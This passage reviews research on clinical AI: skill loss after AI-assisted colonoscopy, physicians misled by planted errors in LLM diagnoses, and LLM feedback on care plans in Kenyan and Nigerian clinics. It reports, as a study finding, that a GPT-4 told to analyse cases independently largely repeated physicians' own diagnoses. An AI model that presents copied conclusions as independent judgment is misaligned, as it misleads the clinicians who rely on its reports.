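If AI raises detection by eight points, as in the pooled trials, and unaided detection falls by six, as in Poland, the AI would have to run in more than 43% of examinations for overall detection to rise. It ran in 53% of the later Polish examinations, but overall detection fell to 24.0% because detection was below the old rate even with AI.

American data look much better. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared randomly selected veterans' facilities that received the software with others that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The veterans' study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies and had a comparison group,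 so it is far stronger evidence on overall detection than the Polish figures, but it did not test what the doctors could do with the software off.

### Lost skills, missing skills and bad habits

People use "deskilling" for several problems that need different remedies. A doctor who has lost a skill needs retraining. A trainee who never acquired the skill, a problem some researchers call "never-skilling", needs the practice that the tool replaced. A doctor who has picked up a bad habit from the tool may still have the skill and only need to change how she works.

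The Polish result, if real, looks more like a habit than forgetting. Doctors with almost three decades of experience are unlikely to forget within a few months what an adenoma looks like, but they could quickly get used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around it. The eye-tracking experiment and Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion that the effect fades both fit this explanation.

Two of the published letters disagree about how worrying such a change would be. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they find. They regard this as safe if hospitals preserve enough unaided skill for when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Levartovsky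 and Kopylov, in the same correspondence, worry that doctors will look for the software's markings instead of polyps. They are especially concerned about serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer and which the software does less to help doctors find.

There is little evidence on how AI affects trainees' unaided skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that AI helped trainees find more adenomas in randomised trials, but those trials measured detection with the AI on. An editorial that Calafiore describes warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, which could hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

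The best evidence on what inexperienced doctors retain comes from the seven in Norway, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after its removal. The rise may not reflect learning, because three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Among the other four, the rate barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. The last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so one might have hoped for more progress, but Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies even without AI.

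These doctors already knew the basics, and the Japanese study excluded novices. The closest study of beginners is *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective comparison of six doctors' later independent work. Those who had trained with AI had better quality measures, but with only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain this result.

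### What clinicians could lose if AI wrote the plans

No study appears to have measured how well clinicians compose care plans on their own after a period of using AI to draft them, and Sánchez's search found none. Researchers who tested language models with clinicians in Kenya have raised the concern that this skill could decline.

There is reason to expect complete care plans to erode doctors' skills more than polyp software does. A doctor using polyp software still does the whole examination herself, so she keeps practising most of the skill. A doctor who receives a finished plan may skip the task altogether. If she were treating the hypothetical man with pneumonia, she would no longer have to weigh levofloxacin against an antibiotic that interacts less with his warfarin. She also wouldn't have to work out that blood cultures should come before the first dose, because antibiotics can stop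 the bacteria from growing in the laboratory. And she would get less practice at asking what else he needs, which is how she would notice that the clotting test was missing.

A clinician would need her unaided skills even if the AI never went offline, because she uses them to check its care plans. Polyp-detection software poses a milder version of this problem, since doctors still have to find the polyps it misses.

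A decline in doctors' planning skills would also be harder to detect. Endoscopy units can track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, but hospitals don't routinely measure how often a doctor's plan leaves out something important.

On the other hand, doctors could learn from good drafts. A doctor who repeatedly sees a clotting test listed next to levofloxacin and warfarin may start ordering it unprompted. The effect probably depends on whether she thinks about the case before reading the draft, and some evidence from outside medicine addresses that question.

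### An experiment on persistence

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked on problems with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

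| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap in solving shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

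How well people later solved problems alone seemed to depend on how they had used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

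The comparison group had also done all the earlier problems unaided, so part of the gap may reflect practice that the AI users missed. That is closer to never acquiring a skill than to losing one. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts or builds up. Doctors also have years of training, and they cannot skip a patient as easily as participants could skip a fraction problem. The results support the idea that ready-made answers can reduce later effort, but they cannot be used to estimate how much a doctor's planning would suffer.

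### Proposed safeguards

The most common proposal is scheduled practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of routine work or simulation with the system off, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov want AI-free sessions for trainees and structured tests of competence.

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The society recommends that doctors have basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI, and that units monitor detection rates before, during and after its introduction. A unit could withdraw the AI if results got worse. The society makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because the evidence is too limited. These positions are expert opinions,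 which the society adopted by vote.

No trial appears to have tested whether any of these measures preserves clinicians' skill. Existing studies offer only indirect and conflicting evidence about unaided practice. The Japanese doctors regularly worked in rooms without AI and showed no decline. The Polish doctors also had regular AI-free days, but their detection on those days fell. If the Polish effect is real, switching the AI off from time to time is not enough. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed.

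Another option is to change how the tool gives help. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised study of high school students in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed their later unaided work, and a version designed to support learning partly reduced the harm. The equivalent for care plans would be for the doctor to enter her own plan before seeing the AI's. This keeps her practising but loses much of the time a draft could save.

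A hospital could limit that loss by withholding the draft in a small random sample of cases, which would also let it track how well doctors plan care unaided. But if the drafts are better than what doctors write alone, the patients in that sample would get worse care. Simulated cases avoid this problem, although doctors may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

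## Physicians given wrong diagnoses by a language model

A doctor's unaided skill protects patients only if she still uses it when shown a plausible wrong answer. Researchers have tested whether physicians do so by giving them vignettes (written patient cases) with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. In a trial in Pakistan, diagnoses were clearly worse when the advice was flawed, but it is less clear how much of the difference was due to AI.

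### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

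The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains the scoring. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a top diagnosis, and named up to three next steps. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describe a scoring scheme of the same form with 19 points per case, which divide up like this:

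| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each one | 12 |
| Top diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

So the score mostly measures how well a physician argues for and against possible diagnoses, and depends little on what she would do for the patient.

Physicians in the group with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9; 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). On the top diagnosis alone, they scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5% in the other group, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points.

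These averages probably understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice, because half of the recommendations in the first group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points, or 23 using the unadjusted averages. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the physicians who never consulted it, the drop among those who did was nearer 40 points.

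The physicians' 20 hours of AI training did not prevent the problem. The trial could not test whether the training helped, because all of them had taken the course.

### What a group without AI would add

Every physician in the trial could see AI advice, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of sound advice with the harm of flawed advice. The two effects cannot be measured separately from this trial.

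The unadjusted averages imply a score of about 62% on the three flawed cases, again assuming that the groups did equally well on the others. What this means depends on how the same physicians would have scored without AI:

| Assumed score without AI | Gain from sound advice | Loss from flawed advice |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 23 points | none |
| 75% | 10 points | 13 points |
| 85% | none | 23 points |

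In the first row, the flawed advice did no harm, and the physicians only missed out on help. In the last row, the AI could only worsen their performance. The middle row is the most plausible guess because American physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 75% with conventional resources, but they were different doctors in a different health system.

If the middle row is right, AI advice would raise the average score unless it was wrong in more than about 43% of cases. That error rate is far higher than anyone would accept from a clinical product, though lower than the rate in the flawed half of this trial. The average score also doesn't measure severity, so a few bad misses could outweigh many small improvements.

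### Bad information or bad information from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote in reply to the trial that its result may reflect the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also reason worse afterwards. Qazi and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT with any other source, so they cannot rule this out.

The remedy depends on whether doctors are especially prone to accept mistakes from a machine or would accept any plausible mistake, though the distinction makes no difference to the patient. Warnings about AI might help if the machine is the reason. If any plausible mistake has the same effect, such warnings don't address the problem, and doctors need some independent way to check the content.

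A trial could separate the two explanations by keeping the advice identical and changing only its stated source. Some physicians would read that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a senior colleague. Within each group, some would receive correct advice and some wrong advice. The part of the effect specific to AI would be

$$(C_{AI} - W_{AI}) - (C_{colleague} - W_{colleague})$$

where $C$ and $W$ are the average scores with correct and wrong advice. A result near zero would support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and a clearly positive one would support automation bias. A further group with no advice would show how much of each gap is harm.

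With separate groups of physicians, such a trial would need about four times as many people, or roughly 180, to estimate a difference between two differences with the same precision. It would need fewer if each physician saw advice from both sources on different cases. The approach is feasible, since *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a study that varied the attributed source of clinical advice.

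The group without AI also matters because doctors and software often make the same mistakes independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. The diagnostic software ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half. The software produced its errors itself, whereas Qazi and colleagues had inserted theirs deliberately.

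When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Doctors would therefore have made many of those 29 errors without seeing the suggestion. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study can't establish that the visible suggestions misled anyone.

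When the doctors could see the software, they also included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often, by about 12 points. At least one author is affiliated with the developer, Medsys AI. The doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably exaggerates the software's benefit.

Rodman and Zwaan make a related argument in a 2026 article. According to a summary, *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, they want researchers to ask whether a clinician and an AI together do better than human reasoning alone. Neither group in the Pakistani trial allows that comparison.

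### Trying to nudge doctors out of it

The same team then tested a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The trial enrolled 72 physicians, although the planned number was 50, according to the registration reproduced in Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and those for three vignettes contained planted errors.

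The control group saw the recommendations in the standard format. The nudge group first saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical datasets, as a starting point for how far to trust it. According to the copy of the registration on Syfrah, they then saw a colour-coded confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence. The registration gives no results.

The two parts of the nudge could have opposite effects. A high accuracy figure might reassure doctors and make them more likely to accept a wrong answer. The confidence signal can help only if it tends to turn red when the advice is wrong, and a green signal beside an error would be worse than no signal. Because the nudge group saw both parts, comparing the two groups cannot show the effect of each part.

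The effect on correct advice is as important as the effect on errors, because a nudge that makes doctors suspicious of everything would also make them reject good recommendations. Suppose the nudge raises scores by $a$ points when the advice is wrong and lowers them by $b$ points when it is right. If a share $w$ of the advice is wrong, the nudge helps on average only when

$$wa > (1 - w)b$$

An experiment that plants many errors can make a nudge look more useful than it would be in practice. In the trial, half of the advice was wrong, so any nudge that gained more on the flawed cases than it lost on the sound ones would look useful. In a clinic where 10% of the advice was wrong, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss for the nudge to help. For example, a nudge that gained 12 points on flawed cases and lost 2 on sound ones would raise the average by 5 points in the trial but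 lower it by 0.6 in the clinic.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's might protect their judgment as well as their skill, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests.

Everett and colleagues randomised 70 American physicians to see an AI's analysis either before or after forming their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. That difference could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI alone averaged 87%.

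Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the top diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. This goes against the usual advice to let the doctor think first. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI was mostly right, so a workflow that makes doctors follow it more will tend to raise their scores. The trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

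There were some signs of harm. Among physicians who answered first, scores on those decisions fell in 8% of cases after they reviewed the AI's analysis and rose in 36%. In one case, the AI said a patient had a fever when the vignette recorded a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. It acknowledged the error at once when the physician pointed it out.

The trial also found that the AI did not reliably analyse cases independently of physicians' answers. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system together with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case itself before considering those answers. In a sample of cases, its "independent" list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any physician's answers, its list contained all three diagnoses another physician had given for the same case only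 3% of the time.

A doctor who gets such a second opinion may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it has partly copied her answer. This seems fairly easy to fix, since the software could analyze the case before it receives her answer and hide the result until she has committed to one.

The main evidence for letting the doctor go first comes from dermatology. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each physician saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong on two or three on average. The researchers varied whether the doctor or the AI went first. They also varied the explanation shown with the AI's answer: a confidence figure only, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

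Whether the AI or the physician went first made no detectable difference to the physicians' final accuracy, but it did affect deference. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

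The data don't fully support that conclusion. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a gap of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference is also poor for such a hard task. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician with that success rate would get two images wrong about 78% of the time without following any advice, and would then count as deferential.

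The low starting point also weakens the study's more reassuring result, that wrong AI advice barely reduced physicians' accuracy, because they had very little accuracy to lose. The 623 members of the public in the same research had an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole, and started at about 70%. When the advice came with written explanations, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 21 points and right advice raised it by 13. But Xu and colleagues found that medical students deferred more than physicians on the same images, which is better evidence that experience helps.

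Despite these problems, asking doctors to answer first may be sensible. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a version in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The AI would be used to widen the doctor's thinking, and a wrong suggestion would be one possibility among several. Xu and colleagues did not test this version.

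### When outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who trusts bad advice might still learn from her patients' outcomes that it is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

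The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and label | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
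|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices produced misleading data. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. Applying the programmed recovery rates to the doctors' average choices gives a recovery rate of about 65% for those patients and 48% for the others. A doctor who looked only at the overall recovery rates would think the AI had been right. To see the mistake, she had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average doctor left only about three of her 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

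That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, where recovery was equally common in every group. The doctors still rated the drug as moderately effective, and more so for the patients the AI had favoured. Some may have misunderstood the scale. Since 70% of treated patients recovered, a doctor who reported that rate without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway would give a rating near 70. But this can't explain why the ratings were higher for the patients the AI had favoured.

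It is less clear that the doctors were unreasonable. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to rely on established classifications and may have assumed that this was one. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their view of this system's reliability detectably affected how often they gave the drug.

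Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification that they did not explicitly describe as coming from AI. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, but comparing the two studies isn't a direct test of that argument because they used different kinds of participants.

### From a single answer to a care plan

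None of these experiments tested complete care plans, so the implications for plans are inference.

A doctor is closest to the position of the physicians in Pakistan when a care plan has the wrong diagnosis, such as pneumonia for the hypothetical 79-year-old when he actually has heart failure. The error may be more convincing in a full plan, because the tests, antibiotic and follow-up all fit the mistaken diagnosis.

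Omissions are less like what the researchers tested. The doctor can check a wrong diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, but if the plan leaves out this man's clotting test, she has nothing to check. A confidence signal wouldn't help either, because it only rates items that are in the plan, so the plan could show twelve green signals and still be unsafe.

Doctors may also be more open to influence on treatment and tests than on the reasoning behind a diagnosis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first gained 14.9 points on the top diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's analysis, compared with 6.8 points on the whole score. Care plans consist mostly of next steps, so the same openness that helps when the AI is right could let bad orders through when it is wrong. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites evidence that advice on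 what to do biases decisions more than descriptive evidence does. For that reason, its software showed predicted outcomes instead of recommending treatments, an approach that would remove most of a care plan's content.

Before seeing the AI's plan, the doctor could enter only her working diagnosis and the two or three risks that worry her most, which would take much less time than writing a full plan. If she wrote "on warfarin, watch for bleeding", she would have a reason to look for the clotting test, and software could check the AI's draft against her list. The AI would have to finish its draft before it received her list, or it might just repeat her concerns and miss risks she had overlooked.

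Hospitals also can't rely on patients' outcomes to reveal bad plans. If doctors nearly always approve the AI's choice of antibiotic for pneumonia, they will see few patients who received a different one, and most patients may recover on either. To find out whether the AI's choice was better, a hospital would need to compare similar patients who received different antibiotics, ideally in a randomised trial.

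## Language models that comment on a clinician's own plan, in Kenya and Nigeria

In tests at clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, clinicians wrote a plan before seeing anything from the language model, which is the order many researchers recommend. The studies involved real patients, so researchers could examine whether better plans led to better care. Reviewers mostly thought the AI had improved the plans, but there is little evidence so far that patients were better off.

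### The clinician drafts and the model comments

The clinician examines the patient and records the symptoms, findings, diagnosis and treatment. The software sends this record to a language model, with instructions about the clinic and local guidelines, and shows her the model's comments. She then changes or keeps her plan. If the doctor treating the hypothetical man with pneumonia had written "levofloxacin", a useful comment would be that he takes warfarin and needs an early clotting test.

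The model can comment on any part of the care plan. But a clinician who ignores the comments keeps her own plan, so the main risk of inattention is that she misses good advice.

The clinicians in both countries had less training than doctors. In Kenya they were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and an internship and then handle most kinds of primary care. In Nigeria they were community health extension workers, whose three-year diploma concentrates on outreach and basic care. Advice could help such clinicians more than it would help doctors, but they may also find it harder to recognise bad advice.

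### How AI Consult grades a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of its tool, AI Consult, as a button in the medical record that let officers choose one of four kinds of feedback. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

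The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever an officer moves on from a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends what she has entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include a summary of guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

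| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

She can acknowledge a red alert and change nothing. If she does change something, the software checks the record again.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of a yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. The alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

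Penda had to decide when to interrupt the officer. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. Penda also decided that missing vital signs deserved a red alert. An early setting that flagged gaps in the patient's history produced so many alerts that Penda relaxed it to avoid alert fatigue.

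### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month settling-in period, visits with AI had 32% fewer history-taking errors, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than visits without it.

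These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool would prevent one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies a fall from about 57% of visits to about 49%. *Editor's Pick*, a comment from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high starting error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the results. The raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes the error rates hard to trust, but it doesn't explain away the result, because it would tend to hide a difference between the groups.

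A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. If two officers both told a patient when to come back but only one wrote it down, that officer's care would look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. Language models' grades of the same notes showed larger improvements than the physicians' grades did, including a 22% reduction in treatment errors when GPT-4.1 was the grader. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors.

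The tool did little until Penda's managers pushed clinicians to use it. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. The software ran silently for clinicians without access so that researchers could compare the groups. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the software faster, appointed champions in each clinic, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

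Resolving alerts took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI compared with 13.0 without. Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour. At five an hour, an extra 3.4 minutes per patient would total 17 minutes.

The share of visits in which the software's first check of any section came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. This is an encouraging sign for clinicians' skills, because officers seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them. The improvement may reflect both better medicine and better form-filling. Rating the same officers' care with the tool switched off would show whether they had gained a skill or risked the deskilling seen in some studies of polyp-detection software.

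### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of patient outcomes with and without AI Consult. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

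The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

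After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, but this interval ranges from a substantial benefit to a slight harm. The reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which now looks far too hopeful. If every failure came from a treatment error and the AI prevented 13% of them, as in the earlier study, failures would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own assumptions about clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, 139,000. The true benefit could easily be smaller, since patients also get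 worse for reasons no plan would have prevented.

The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. Anything they had learned from it would narrow the difference between the groups.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The AI group had slightly more failures, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, yet the adjusted result favours the AI. This reversal can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In the hypothetical example below, the AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic.

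| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, few failures | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B, many failures | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The AI group looks worse overall only because most of its patients went to Clinic B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The trial's groups were very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure, or staff there recorded failures more thoroughly, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse. A few officers with unusually many failures could have a similar effect. The adjusted analysis is fairer because it allows for differences between clinics and between officers. But it is still weak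 evidence of benefit, because the trial had fewer than 200 failures in total and the result changed direction with adjustment.

Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and readers would not guess from it that the AI group had eight more failures. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is less impressive than it sounds because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

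### Better plans and similar prescriptions

The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the treatment plans higher in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 1.71 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). If half of the plans without AI reached a given rating, this odds ratio would mean that about 63% did with AI.

This improvement didn't show up in the specific decisions the researchers checked. Officers using AI prescribed antibiotics to 76% of a group of feverish patients, compared with 79% for officers without it. Among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17.4% started treatment when officers had AI and 23.5% when they didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so these checks could have missed a modest improvement. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, more than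 the four cents the model cost to run.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't take

The clearest evidence on oversight comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts in the trial. The expert panel judged the advice and then how the officer responded to it.

| The panel's finding | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
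| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Officer's decision to follow it or not was justified | 28.4% |

This is mostly under-reliance, the opposite of the automation bias in the Pakistani trial. Officers did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases. Even if the panel disapproved of every case of full adherence, it must have considered at least 521 of these 805 decisions unjustified. By contrast, most overrides of drug interaction alerts in intensive care appear appropriate.

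The panel may have been too harsh, because an officer might know that a drug is out of stock or that the patient cannot pay for another test, and not write it down. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time, though it is seldom wrong, so advice can be safe and appropriate without being worth acting on. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, although incentives had mattered a lot in the earlier rollout.

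*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 records from the 2024 version and found that clinicians ignored most of the advice but still let through more than half of the harmful recommendations. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the clinician's first notes had posed a risk that the final notes fully removed.

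In the trial, the officers remained fully responsible for their patients' care. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The software keeps a log, which can be used afterwards to establish what a clinician could have known. Korom and colleagues describe a young adult with chest pain who died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. The software was running silently and had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they did not appear reliably at that stage of the rollout.

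### The same patients, seen twice, in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan, received the model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated both plans without being told which was the revised one.

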